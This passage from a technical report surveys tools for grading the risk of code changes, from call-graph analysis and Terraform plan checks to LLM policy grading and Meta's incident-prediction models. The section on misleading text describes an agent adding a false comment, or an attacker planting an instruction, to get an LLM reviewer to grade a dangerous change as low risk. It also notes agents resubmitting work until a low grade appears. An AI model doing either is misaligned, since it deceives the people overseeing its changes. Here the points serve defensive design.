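set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
...
command = args.cmd(...)
```

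The second line creates a `RecordCommand`, but that name doesn't appear there. A tool that reads the code without running it may miss the connection and everything further down the chain. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, used the analysis tool Joern to search asciinema's call graph from the program's starting points. The search marked 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those ran when the researchers used the program. Restoring four missing links made 50 of them reachable. The researchers chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a hand-drawn graph, so the typical error rate is probably lower.

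Tools that trace which functions call each other may miss many of the calls. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a test of one such tool, PyCG, on 50 Python projects. PyCG failed completely on 11 of them, and on the other 39 it found only 49% of the calls that occurred when the programs ran. *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, 2025) describes existing methods for JavaScript as "neither sound nor complete", meaning they miss real calls and include impossible ones.

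Wang and colleagues avoid call graphs by matching names. If a test mentions `magnify`, their tool lists every function with that name as a possible match, then removes some unlikely matches using records of earlier runs. Across 500 commits in ten projects, it selected every affected test file for 99.6% of commits and skipped about 70% of test files. These results are encouraging for shared helpers, although a common name like `get` would match a lot of unrelated code.

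Configuration changes are harder to trace because nothing calls a configuration file. A program might look up `"new_checkout"` in a file that it downloads from another service, and no call graph of the program contains that file. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, a change to a database permission affected a query, then a generated file, and then every server. Where GitLab has a graph of the code, it plans to count the services that depend on a change. Elsewhere, it plans to match file paths against patterns, and it lists the resulting loss of accuracy as an open question.

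Adding a language model helps only a little so far. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) gave models a bug report, the main edit and a list of connected code, and asked what else the edit affected. The best version scored 33.3% on F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The programs were in Java, which is easier to analyse than Python. An answer counted as right only if developers had changed that code as a result of the main edit, so some answers marked wrong may have been code that was affected but needed no edit.

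### Checkers for one kind of file

General-purpose tools do poorly on the files that often matter most, but some of those files have checkers of their own.

**Infrastructure plans.** Terraform can write its plan in a form that other programs read. For the one-line encryption edit that nearly destroyed a database, the plan would contain something like this:

```
"actions": ["delete", "create"],
"replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
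```

The first line shows that Terraform would destroy the database and build a new one, and the second shows which setting causes this. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, a program that searches the actions for "delete" will find every kind of deletion, including replacements.

Open Policy Agent is a tool that checks data against written rules, and its tutorial *Terraform* shows how to use it to score the plan. Deleting a server adds 10 points, and creating or modifying one adds 1. For a group of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, deleting adds 100 points, creating adds 10 and modifying adds 1. The tutorial's sample rules approve a plan automatically if it scores under 30 and changes no permissions.

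The sample needs changes before anyone copies it. It gives no weight to databases, so a plan that destroyed one would add nothing to the score. It would also miss permission changes, because it matches only the exact type `aws_iam`, and Amazon's real types have longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. A safer version would give any type it doesn't recognise a score above the limit.

Some values in a plan remain unknown until Terraform carries out the changes, and the plan doesn't show how many customers depend on a server. A team can save a plan and have Terraform carry out exactly those changes, but a plain `apply` command makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the gate graded.

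**Migration checkers.** Squawk parses each statement in a migration and checks it against a list of rules, which include rules on dropped columns, dropped tables and changed column types. Postgres Weekly reproduces the reasons for some of the rules, and these reasons mostly concern locks that block reads or writes.

A tool can't give reliable warnings from the migration file alone. An early version of Squawk warned about any new column with a default value, because PostgreSQL versions before 11 rewrote the whole table to add one. Users can now specify which PostgreSQL version they run, but Squawk still can't determine how large the table is or whether running code uses a column. It flags a column drop whether or not the team has prepared for it over several releases, so a person has to check.

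A dependency review compares the packages and versions listed in the old and new lockfiles. It can then look up the age, installation scripts and known security flaws of each new or updated package.

Known flaws are an unreliable sign of risk. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a study in which 92% of the alerts from one type of scanner were false, often because the project never ran the flawed code. Hiding every alert for code that looks unreachable can hide warnings about code that does run, because it relies on the same incomplete call graphs. In asciinema and a second program that the two researchers tested, five of the six security warnings were in functions marked unreachable, but all five functions ran. A lookup of known flaws also can't detect a malicious version that nobody has reported yet, so the version's age is a useful extra check.

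### Language models and written policies

None of these checkers would recognise that `check_owner=False` exposes customers' records. A language model might, if someone asks it the right question. Unblocked's *Risk Assessment*, the documentation for a commercial review tool, shows how to write such questions down. Each policy has a name, a grade and a criterion in ordinary language. A team worried about edits like the one to the helper could write this:

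```
- policy: Access to records
  risk: highest
  criteria: >
    The change could let a user read or alter
    records that belong to someone else.
```

The tool first runs a normal AI review. If that finds no problems, it checks the change against each policy separately and uses the highest grade among the policies that match. It approves changes graded "low" or "lowest" and leaves the rest for a person, with an explanation. It reads the policies from the repository's default branch, so a change can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

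Each policy sets a minimum grade, because a change gets the highest grade of all the policies it matches. One of Unblocked's sample policies gives a high grade to any change to a database schema or migration, so it would hold a change that adds a harmless optional column as well as one that drops a table. A second policy that grades optional columns as low-risk would not lower the grade. The team would have to narrow the first policy, for example to migrations that delete, rename or convert existing data.

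Specific criteria probably also get better answers. Anand showed five models a set of commits and asked whether each one preserved the program's behaviour. When the models answered no, a particular test had failed in only 29% to 33% of cases, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When Anand asked whether that test would still pass, the models' predictions of failure were right 71% to 97% of the time. Their answers to the first question may still have been correct, since a commit can change behaviour that the test doesn't cover, but such a broad question is a poor way to find out whether a specific behaviour has changed. Similarly, asking whether a change could expose another customer's records should work better than asking whether it is risky.

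#### Confidence and consistency

GitLab plans to show a confidence level beside each grade, so that borderline cases look different from clear ones. A team could also send a change to a person whenever the model's confidence in a low grade falls below a threshold, such as 90%. This helps only if the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, which the team would have to check against its own past changes.

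Asking a model the same question several times gives another measure of confidence, but the model can be consistently wrong. In the experiments by Stengg and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave consistent results 99.62% of the time over three runs, yet the single-prompt version that used it had an F1 score of only 27%. When Anand renamed variables in the tests without changing their meaning, about 4% of the verdicts changed, close to the variation between runs with no edit.

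Because of this variation, an agent that keeps resubmitting its work can get a low grade by chance. If a model wrongly gives a dangerous change a low grade in 5% of independent runs, the chance of at least one low grade in ten submissions is about 40%. A simple defence is to keep the highest grade that any version of the change has received until a person lowers it.

#### Missing facts and misleading text

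The edited lines alone don't show how many rows a table has, which flags are on or what another team's service relies on. A model may also receive only part of the change. Anand's experiment cut each change off at 12,000 characters, which is about 300 lines of 40 characters. If a grading tool has a similar limit, it should send longer changes to a person, because otherwise an author could hide the important edit past the cutoff.

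The text of the change can also mislead the model. Suppose the agent adds this comment above the helper:

```
# Ownership is now checked by the gateway.
```

The edit may be safe if the agent's explanation is true, but if it is false, customers can read one another's records. The gateway's code may be in a different repository, so the model can't check the explanation and may accept it. The agent could have misunderstood the system without meaning to deceive anyone. An attacker could be more direct and write a comment telling automated reviewers to grade the change as low risk.

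A tool can partly defend against misleading comments and descriptions by grading the change twice, once with them and once without, and keeping the higher grade. Misleading function names and text inside the program would remain, so the most dangerous subjects still need minimum grades that the model can't lower.

### The five-file change, graded again

Suppose the team runs all these tools on the five-file change. The dependency review finds one updated package, which has been public for a month and runs no installation script.

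| Edit | Path rule | What the tools find | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction in the login code | High | The syntax trees match | Low |
| Optional column | High | Nothing deleted, renamed or converted | Medium |
| Package update | Medium | One established version, no script | Medium |
| README advice | Low | No program reads it | Low |
| Default value in the shared helper | Medium | Many callers, and a match with the record-access policy | Highest |

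The path rule's two worst errors disappear. If the agent submits the edits separately, the comment edit can merge without waiting for the security team, and a person reviews the helper edit. If it submits them together, the change still needs review, but the report identifies the helper edit as the part to check.

The optional column's new grade is more accurate, but the migration can still block a table if it has to wait behind a long query, and no tool can predict that by reading the file.

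The package keeps its medium grade because nobody has read the new code inside it. A month without complaints is reassuring but doesn't prove that the code is safe. The README could also be misgraded, because a coding agent following its installation advice may run any command it contains.

The helper's new grade is the most valuable correction but also the most fragile, because a misleading comment could lead the model to the wrong grade. The team can make it more reliable with a mechanical rule that gives at least a high grade to any changed default in a function with more than, say, 20 callers. That rule needs no judgment from a model, but it works only if the call graph contains most of the callers, and in Python it may not.

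## Do experts' path lists or models of past incidents catch more outages?

Path rules and automatic checkers depend on people deciding in advance which edits are dangerous. A company with a long record of incidents can compare those decisions with what broke. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison at Meta, testing experts' lists of risky paths against two statistical models that held back the same share of changes. The lists would have caught about 38% of the changes that caused incidents, compared with 56% for a file-history model and 61% for a change-level model.

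This is good evidence that a file's record helps predict incidents, but much weaker evidence about how serious those incidents will be, because the study didn't weight them by severity.

### From risky files to risky changes

Statistical models of software faults go back about 40 years, and most score files or larger parts of a program. This works because faults cluster in a few files. Mockus and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1% of a project's files were involved in more than 60% of the faults that customers reported.

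*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) illustrates a practical drawback of scoring files. A model may flag a file a year after a developer edited it, when nobody knows which edit caused the trouble and the developer has forgotten why they made the edit. A model that scores each change can warn the developer immediately.

Audris Mockus, the lead author of the Meta study, published an early model of this kind with David Weiss in 2000, for the software of a large telephone switch. The model's inputs included how many subsystems and files a piece of work touched and how many lines it added. Work by more experienced programmers was less likely to cause a failure.

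Kamei and colleagues extended the idea to more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used 14 measures in five groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Spread | Subsystems, folders and files edited, and how evenly the edit is divided among the files |
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files beforehand |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug |
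| History | How many developers have edited these files, how long ago the last edits were, and how many separate changes made those last edits |
| Experience | The author's past changes, the same total with recent work counting more, and the author's past changes to these subsystems |

Most of these are simple counts. The evenness measure is entropy, which for a change to *n* files is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) ÷ log₂ n

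where each p is one file's share of the edited lines. A change that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 0.92 out of 1. One that edits 58, 1 and 1 lines scores 0.15. The first is probably harder to review because the reviewer has to understand three files well.

None of the 14 measures describes what a file controls, so an edit to a login check would get the same score as an edit of the same size to a help page with the same history.

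The model flagged 64% of the changes that caused bugs, and 34% of the changes it flagged had caused one. In the open-source projects, developers made 9.4 changes on an average day. The model flagged 3.4 of them, and 1.3 of those had caused a bug.

Some measures had opposite effects in different projects. An experienced author lowered the risk in three open-source projects but raised it in two others, perhaps because experienced developers get the hardest work. A team therefore can't simply copy another project's formula. It also has to refit its own, because these models get worse over time, according to evidence cited in *KG-Commit* (2026). *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) attributes the limited use of such models in industry to their uneven performance. The 14 measures remain the usual starting point for research, and *Raise or Check?* (Kato,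 Shirai and colleagues, 2026) still describes Kamei's model as representative.

### Working out which change caused a bug

To fit such a model, researchers need to know which past changes caused bugs. Few projects record this, so most studies infer it with a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works backwards from repairs:

1. Search the descriptions of changes for words such as "fixed" or "bug", and confirm each repair in the project's bug tracker where possible.
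2. List the lines that the repair altered or deleted.
3. Find the change that last edited each of those lines, and label it as a cause of the bug.

SZZ's weak point is its assumption that the repaired lines caused the problem. In the earlier example, an edit to a shared helper stopped it from checking by default whether a record belongs to the person requesting it. Suppose a customer then sees someone else's invoice, and a developer fixes the invoice page by making it request the check explicitly. SZZ traces the repaired line to the last change that touched it, a harmless one from months before, and labels that change as the cause. The helper edit is still labeled safe. A model trained on these labels will overestimate the risk of changes to invoice pages and underestimate the risk of changes to shared helpers.

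The original method has no old lines to trace when a repair only adds lines. It can also wrongly identify harmless changes as the cause when a repair includes unrelated tidying.

These errors are common. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) tested SZZ on 200 Linux kernel repairs in which the developer had named the change at fault. About half of the changes that SZZ blamed were real causes (precision 0.49), and it found 60% of the real causes. *AgentSZZ* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of causes can't be reached through line history. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) found that more than 13% of the Linux causes they studied shared no file with the repair.

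Wrong labels affect both the model and its evaluation. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers added realistic errors to the labels, and the models' ability to find faulty code suffered most. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) gives an example in which 25 of 100 pieces of software are faulty, but the labelling method marks 50 as faulty. If those 50 include the real 25, a perfect model would appear to miss half the faults.

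AI agents are now much better at finding the cause of a bug. Risse and Böhme had an agent search the history of the repaired files, and its F1 score on the Linux data was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the original method. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code a whole repository and no set procedure, and it scored 0.771 on 79 Java repairs. When they examined its failures, they found that some of the developers' labels were wrong or ambiguous. The score rose to 0.938 after they rebuilt the data set, though starting the corrections from Claude Code's failures may have favoured it.

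Meta's engineers investigate every incident and record the trigger, which is often one or more specific changes, so Meta didn't have to infer its labels. Mockus and colleagues know of only one earlier publication in which the development team had explicitly labelled causes, the telephone-switch study from 2000. Meta's labels mark changes that disrupted the service, while SZZ marks any change that someone later fixed.

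### Why capture rate suits rare incidents

Accuracy, the share of changes that a model classifies correctly, is almost useless when incidents are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes cause an incident:

| Gate | Changes held | Incident-causing changes captured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds nothing | 0 | 0 of 10 | 99.9% |
| Holds 20% at random | 2,000 | 2 of 10 | 79.9% |
| Holds the 20% with the highest scores | 2,000 | 6 of 10 | 80.0% |

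The gate that does nothing has the best accuracy, and the useful gate is barely more accurate than the random one. Capture rate separates them clearly, at 0% for the gate that does nothing, 20% for the random gate and 60% for the useful one. Any gate can capture everything by holding every change, so a fair comparison also requires the gates to hold the same share of changes. Meta sets that share by running the model on three to six months of changes and setting the threshold at the score that, say, 20% of them exceed.

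Most of the changes that a gate holds will be harmless. In this example, the useful gate holds 1,994 harmless changes and six bad ones. If a review takes ten minutes, the average that *SENTRY* gave for financial institutions, 2,000 reviews take 333 hours. If the reviewers catch all six bad changes, the gate saves time overall when each incident would have taken more than about 56 hours to handle. The reviewers may miss some, because "captured" means only that the gate would have flagged the change.

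Counting changes can also hide the effort of reading them. Kamei and colleagues ranked changes by risk and assumed that reviewers read from the top until they had covered 20% of all edited lines. The reviewers would have found only 5% of the bug-causing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. They would have found 20% by choosing changes at random. The riskiest changes tended to be very long, so they used up the reviewers' time. When Kamei and colleagues instead ranked changes by predicted risk per edited line, reviewers would have found 35% on average with the same effort.

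A team that wants to delay risky changes until after a holiday can reasonably count changes. If people have to read everything the gate holds, the team should also count lines.

### Meta's three gates

Meta needed the comparison for its code freezes, the periods when it limits changes because traffic is high or few engineers are at work. It once blocked all changes during freezes, which annoyed engineers whose work couldn't affect users. It then switched to rules based on file paths. A manager in each area of the codebase chose an expert, who wrote patterns for the paths to protect. Some of these paths accepted no changes during a freeze. For others, an author could still land a change but had to give a reason and sometimes get the expert's approval.

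Mockus and colleagues found that these path lists would have held 27.3% of past changes. They fitted their models on a year of data, tested them on a separate six months, and set the thresholds so that each model also held 27.3%.

| Gate | Incident-causing changes captured | Odds of capture | Odds ratio against experts' paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 27.3% | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Experts' paths | 38% | 0.61 | 1 |
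| File-history model | 56.0% | 1.27 | 2.1 |
| Change-level model | 60.8% | 1.55 | 2.5 |

The odds of capture are the share captured divided by the share missed. They are 0.61 for the experts' paths (38 ÷ 62) and 1.55 for the change-level model (60.8 ÷ 39.2), which gives an odds ratio of 2.5 (1.55 ÷ 0.61). The paper also gives the experts' figure as 38.5%, which lowers the ratios slightly, to 2.0 and 2.5.

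The model caught 1.6 times as many incidents as the experts' lists (60.8% against 38%), not 2.5 times as many, which would misread the odds ratio of 2.5. According to the paper's abstract, the two models could "un-freeze 2 and 2.5 times more changes". That can't be literally true of this test, because the experts' lists let 72.7% of changes through, and twice that would be more than all of them.

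Both models would have caught considerably more incident-causing changes than the experts' path lists. Of every 100 such changes, the path lists would have missed 62, the file-history model 44 and the change-level model 39. The five-point difference between the models is less certain, because the paper doesn't give the number of incidents in the test. If there were 200, the difference would be about ten incidents.

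#### Was the test fair to the experts?

The experts' lists were coarser than the models because Meta's codebase was too big for the experts to judge file by file. They marked whole groups of paths, which contained safe files as well as risky ones. They also couldn't tune their lists to hold a chosen share of changes, as Meta could with the models.

The experts may also have had a different aim. The paper describes their task both as marking the paths where a change was most likely to cause an incident and as marking the paths they considered most important. An expert following the second description might mark a payment system's paths because a failure there would be disastrous, even if failures were rare, but that choice would earn no extra credit in the test.

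Extra care around folders known to be dangerous could also have lowered the experts' score. If everyone knows that a folder is dangerous, authors test their edits to it more thoroughly and reviewers read them more closely. The folder then causes fewer incidents, so listing it looks like a mistake.

These points weaken the case against expert judgment in general, but the lists still predict poorly how many incidents will happen. They catch 38% of the causes by holding 27.3% of changes, which is only 1.4 times as good as chance.

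### What the models use

Both models are logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a fitted weight, add the results and convert the sum into a probability. Mockus and colleagues chose this method partly because engineers want to know why the gate has held their change. They also tried deep learning on the changes themselves, but it didn't beat the simple models. Meta has since returned to the idea with language models.

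| Subject | File-history model | Change-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | Whether an incident-causing change ever edited the file | The same, for any file in the change |
| Role | Whether the file belongs to a core service | The same, for any file in the change |
| Size and complexity | Lines in the file | Size, and the complexity of the most complex file |
| Spread | Not used | Number of files, and how central they are in the call graph |
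| Age and activity | Number of past changes | Whether all the files are recent, whether the change only creates files, and how long it took |
| People | Not used | Number of reviewers, the author's past edits to these files, and how central the author is in the codebase |
| Testing | Share of lines that tests run | The same, for the best-tested file, and the length of the test plan |

A core service here means critical online code that most of Meta's other organisations use. The label roughly measures how widely code is used, so the file-history model already includes some of what a file controls. The comparison is between two ways of using the file's role: experts' judgment alone, and a simple label combined with the file's history.

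The file-history model scores every file in a change and gives the change the score of its riskiest file:

risk of change = max(risk of file 1, …, risk of file n)

If three files have risks of 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.4%, the change gets the highest, 0.4%. Path rules also take the highest tier. A change to 50 moderately risky files therefore gets the same score as a change to one of them, which is a reason to include the number of files in a change-level model.

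A past incident was by far the strongest predictor in both models, and belonging to a core service came second. The researchers measured each input's strength by how much it improved the model's fit, and the scores are comparable only within a model. In the file-history model, a past incident scored 60,000, core membership 15,000 and file length 3,200, while the other two inputs scored under 700 each. In the change-level model, a past incident scored 488, core membership 91 and size 80, and no other input exceeded 29. The paper's summary of the change-level model lists the number of reviewers and the number of files as the top inputs after past incidents, but they scored only 18 and 24.

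Some of the weights look backwards, because more reviewers and better test coverage both went with higher risk. Mockus and colleagues suggest that engineers sense which changes are dangerous and give them more reviewers and tests, but some of those changes still fail. Removing a reviewer would lower the score without making the change safer. Meta therefore looked for inputs that predicted equally well without implying that less review is safer. Such substitutes were possible because many of the inputs overlap.

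#### Files that the record misjudges

The past-incident flag marks every file in an incident-causing change. If a change edits 30 files and one bad line takes down a service, all 30 get the flag. As the paper defines it, the flag also never expires, so a file stays marked even after engineers rewrite it.

New files have the opposite problem because they have no record. The change-level model lowers the score when all the files in a change are recent, on the reasoning that nothing depends on new code yet. That makes sense for a new feature, but a migration is usually a new file too, and it acts on tables that may be years old. A model like Meta's could therefore give a low score to a migration that drops a column. A team could avoid this by attaching the incident record to the migration folder or to the table that the migration alters.

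The file-history model also can't identify a harmless edit to a risky file. One of the first requests from engineers at Meta was that the gate stop holding changes that only edit comments.

### For a small gate, the file's record is enough

The change-level model did better than the file-history model only when the gate held more than about 20% of changes. Below that level, the file-history model did as well or better. Mockus and colleagues explain that most incidents involve a tiny fraction of files, so a small gate can catch many incidents by holding edits to those files. Holding more changes means choosing among files with less distinctive records, where the details of the change help more.

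Many teams will be below that line. If agents have tripled the number of changes and the number of reviewers hasn't grown, a team may be able to read only 5% or 10% of the changes closely. At that level, Meta's result gives no reason to build the more complicated model, which needs 14 inputs, some of which change during review. The file-history model needs five and can score files in advance.

A small company may have too few incidents to fit even five weights. It could still use the main finding by adding a file to its path list whenever a change to that file causes an incident. This doesn't require estimating probabilities, and the list would grow to include files that have caused incidents as well as those people feared would.

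The 20% crossover comes from one company and probably differs elsewhere. Faults may be more evenly spread in a young codebase, in which case a file's record would help less.

### Results in production

Meta first put the file-history model to a major test during three days of record traffic in July 2023. The gate held 26% of changes. Their authors landed about a third of these by choosing a pre-approved reason, and very few others got through by special approval. About 17% of all changes waited until the freeze ended. The paper reports no incidents in one place and no major incidents in another. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove much, since three days could pass without an incident by luck.

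The change-level model took over for the winter holidays, from mid-November into January. It held back 16% of changes, and authors landed about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed, with 52% fewer incidents. Incidents per landed change fell by about two-thirds (0.48 ÷ 1.42 = 0.34).

Mockus and colleagues call the model "enormously effective", but a comparison of two winters can't separate the gate's effect from everything else that changed at Meta in a year. Testing may have improved, the mix of projects may have shifted, or the previous winter may have been unusually bad. Some incidents also come from hardware faults or traffic surges, which no gate on code can prevent.

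The study's figures suggest that the gate wasn't the only cause of the drop in incidents. Assume, in the new gate's favour, that the previous winter had no gate at all. A gate that holds 16% of changes lets 84% land. To cut incidents per landed change to 34% of their old rate, it must let through only 0.34 × 0.84 = 29% of the incidents and catch the other 71%. In the historical test, the model caught 60.8% while holding 27.3% of changes, and it would catch fewer if it held fewer. The previous winter did have a freeze, so the new gate probably had to catch even more than 71%. Meta may have improved the model by then, and the gate may have made engineers more careful. Either would be a real benefit, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

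The freeze may also have delayed some incidents rather than prevented them. The researchers write that weekend freezes mainly delay incidents until weekdays, when engineers are available to respond. If authors landed the held changes unaltered in January, some of the same faults would have appeared then. A fair count of incidents would include the weeks after the freeze.

A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. Meta could score every change, hold back a random half of those above the threshold, and follow both halves for several months. It could run the trial in an ordinary week, since it might hesitate to release changes it knows are risky during a holiday.

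The winter's 16% gate was also below the 20% crossover. On the historical evidence, the simpler file-history model might have done just as well.

### Every incident counts once

Capture rate treats all incidents alike, and this could reverse the ranking of two gates. In this invented example, 95 minor incidents cost 10 hours each and 5 major ones cost 1,000 hours each:

| Gate | Minor captured | Major captured | Share of incidents | Share of harm |
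|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 61% | 27% |
| B | 35 | 4 | 39% | 73% |

These gates capture almost the same shares of incidents as Meta's change-level model and its experts' paths, but Gate B prevents far more harm. The study doesn't report capture rates by severity, so the experts' lists may or may not have resembled Gate B. The lists might even have caught a smaller share of major incidents than of minor ones.

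In the winter results, the operating cost of dealing with incidents fell by 47%, slightly less than the number of incidents did, so the average incident cost about 10% more to handle than in the previous winter. This could easily be chance, and the cost of responding to an incident isn't the same as the harm to users, but it doesn't suggest that the gate was especially good at stopping the worst incidents.

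A six-month test can also miss faults that are slow to cause harm. Kato and colleagues cite a study of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding faults in open-source programs, in which the median fault had existed for 324 days by the time someone fixed it. If a faulty access rule takes that long to cause a visible incident, the test will count the change that introduced it as harmless. Kato and colleagues also cite research that found models of ordinary bugs not yet practical for predicting security flaws, so a good capture rate for outages may not apply to leaks.

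The obvious improvement is to weight the capture rate by harm:

weighted capture rate = harm from captured incidents ÷ harm from all incidents

Kamei and colleagues gave every bug the same weight because the severity ratings in bug trackers were unreliable. A company could instead weight incidents by measured losses, such as minutes of downtime multiplied by the number of users affected, but it would still have few major incidents to learn from. In the example above, catching one more major incident would raise either gate's weighted rate by 17 percentage points, so a company might need many years of incidents to determine which gate performs better.

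## Does reading the change predict outages better than its location and history?

Meta's two statistical models score a change using its size, its author and the history of its files. They don't use the edited lines, so a corrected comment and a broken login check can get the same score. In 2024, Meta researchers tested whether a language model that reads the change does better. When a gate held the riskiest 10% of changes, the best language model caught 42.3% of incident causes, compared with 27.9% for a logistic regression.

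This is good evidence for reading the change, but it doesn't show that a change's meaning predicts better than its location, because the language model also received the file names. By contrast, a language model did far worse than a conventional classifier in a 2026 study at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, but that test was weak.

### The test behind Meta's Diff Risk Score

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) introduced the language-model version of the Diff Risk Score. They took changes from one organisation within Meta and split them by date, so that each model was trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones. The training set had 855,282 changes from January 2022 to early May 2023, of which 1,981 caused an incident. The test set had 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 caused an incident.

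The regression was the model Meta already used in production. It and the language models received very different inputs:

| Subject | Regression | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Edited code | Its size relative to the file, and whether the change creates files | The added and deleted lines |
| Author's description | Not used | Title and test plan |
| Location | Programming language, and whether the file belongs to a critical service | File names |
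| Record | Past incidents in the same file or folder | Not supplied |
| Complexity and spread | Complexity of the files, and how many the change touches | Not supplied as numbers |
| People | The author's experience, and how many people have edited the files | Not used |

### How a language model produces a risk score

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Abreu and colleagues turned the question of risk into a prediction of this kind:

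1. They wrote out each past change as text, with its title, test plan, file names and edited lines, and added markers that identify the task.
2. They put a 1 at the end if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't.
3. They trained the model to predict that last digit.
4. For a new change, they left the digit off and read the probability that the model gave to a 1.

They call this risk alignment, though it is ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples. They decided against asking a model for a score without fine-tuning it, because without a common standard of risk it might score changes inconsistently. They also couldn't fit several worked examples in one prompt, because the changes were too long for the models of the time.

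The score is useful for ranking changes, but it isn't the chance of an incident. Because incidents are rare, the researchers resampled the training data to have five harmless changes for each change that caused an incident, while the test data had 593 for each. Even if a model's probabilities were accurate for the resampled data, a score of 50% would correspond to a real chance of about 0.8%.

The researchers also tried the language models without tuning them, by training a small separate classifier on each model's internal numerical summaries of the changes.

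### What each model captured

| Model | 5% gate | 10% gate | 50% gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 5.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, untuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, untuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
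| iDiffLlama-13B, tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Both untuned models did worse than the regression at every gate. General familiarity with code was evidently less useful for prediction than a dozen or so well-chosen facts about a change. Tuning the models on past incidents roughly doubled what they captured at the two smaller gates.

The best model was the smaller of the two, with 13 billion parameters against 34 billion. Before tuning it for risk, Meta had trained it on many past changes as well as on finished code. Abreu and colleagues attribute its better performance to the training on past changes, which is plausible, although the two models differed in other ways.

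With 305 incidents, the capture rates at the 10% gate have a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the 14-point lead over the regression is unlikely to be due to chance. The four-point lead at the 50% gate amounts to 12 incidents and could be due to chance.

The researchers then tried the best model in a second organisation at Meta, whose part of the codebase didn't overlap with the first's. Out of 160 incidents, it captured 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% at the three gates, compared with 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4% for that organisation's own regression. The lead at the 10% gate was almost as large as before, even though the model was trained on a different organisation's incidents.

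### One incident in 140 held changes

Even a good gate holds mostly harmless changes. The share that would cause an incident depends on three numbers:

share of held changes that cause an incident = capture rate × base rate ÷ share of changes held

The base rate, the share of all changes that cause an incident, is 305 ÷ 181,052, or 0.168%. With the best model, the 10% gate would have held about 18,100 changes and caught 129 of the 305 that caused incidents, or 42.3%. About one in 140 of the held changes caused an incident (0.423 × 0.00168 ÷ 0.10 = 0.0071).

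| Gate | Changes held | Causes captured | Held changes per cause captured | Released changes per cause missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 113 | 764 |
| 10% | 18,105 | 129 | 140 | 926 |
| 50% | 90,526 | 270 | 335 | 2,586 |

At the 10% gate, the regression would have had to hold 213 changes for each incident cause it caught, and a random gate would have had to hold 594. *SENTRY* gives an average review time of ten minutes. At that rate, reviewers would spend about 23 hours per incident cause using the language model and 36 hours using the regression. Both are probably worth the time for a serious outage, if the reviewers recognise the fault when they reach it.

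Most of the waste occurs because incidents are rare. Even if a perfect ranking put all 305 causes inside the 10% gate, the gate would still hold 59 changes for each of them. Better models can't remove this waste unless the team also holds fewer changes.

The last column matters to anyone who wants to release low-scoring changes without review. Changes below the 10% gate were only about a third less likely to cause an incident than the average change, so falling below the gate is weak evidence that a change is safe. Being in the lower half of the ranking is stronger evidence, since those changes were 77% less likely to cause an incident.

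Meta has since changed the model. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on Llama3-70B and reports that about two in a thousand changes cause incidents. Adams and colleagues explain the score with an example in which a 10% gate captures 60% of incident causes. If the score now performs that well, about one in 99 gated changes would be an incident cause at the 2023 base rate, up from one in 140.

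### Prime Video found the opposite

Prime Video blocks all deployments around live sport. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model intended to let it block only the risky ones. The researchers left out the experience of each change's author and the incident history of the files, to protect developers' privacy and so that the model could work on a new project.

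Their data set had 2,980 commits, of which 149 had caused an incident according to the company's post-incident reports. They described each commit with 28 features in three groups:

- Code-level features describe the structure of the edited files, such as their length, number of methods and depth of nesting.
- Change-level features count the added, deleted and modified lines and the files touched.
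- Qualitative features record the type of change, such as a bug fix, and violations of coding style, such as misplaced spaces.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted most of the features, so the team didn't have to write a separate tool for each programming language. On 60 samples, its values correlated at 0.73 with those from conventional scripts. The team then fed the features into ordinary classifiers, including XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For comparison, they also gave Claude models the change, its description, the extracted features and some business context, and asked them to judge the change directly.

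| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| Random forest, another tree method | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
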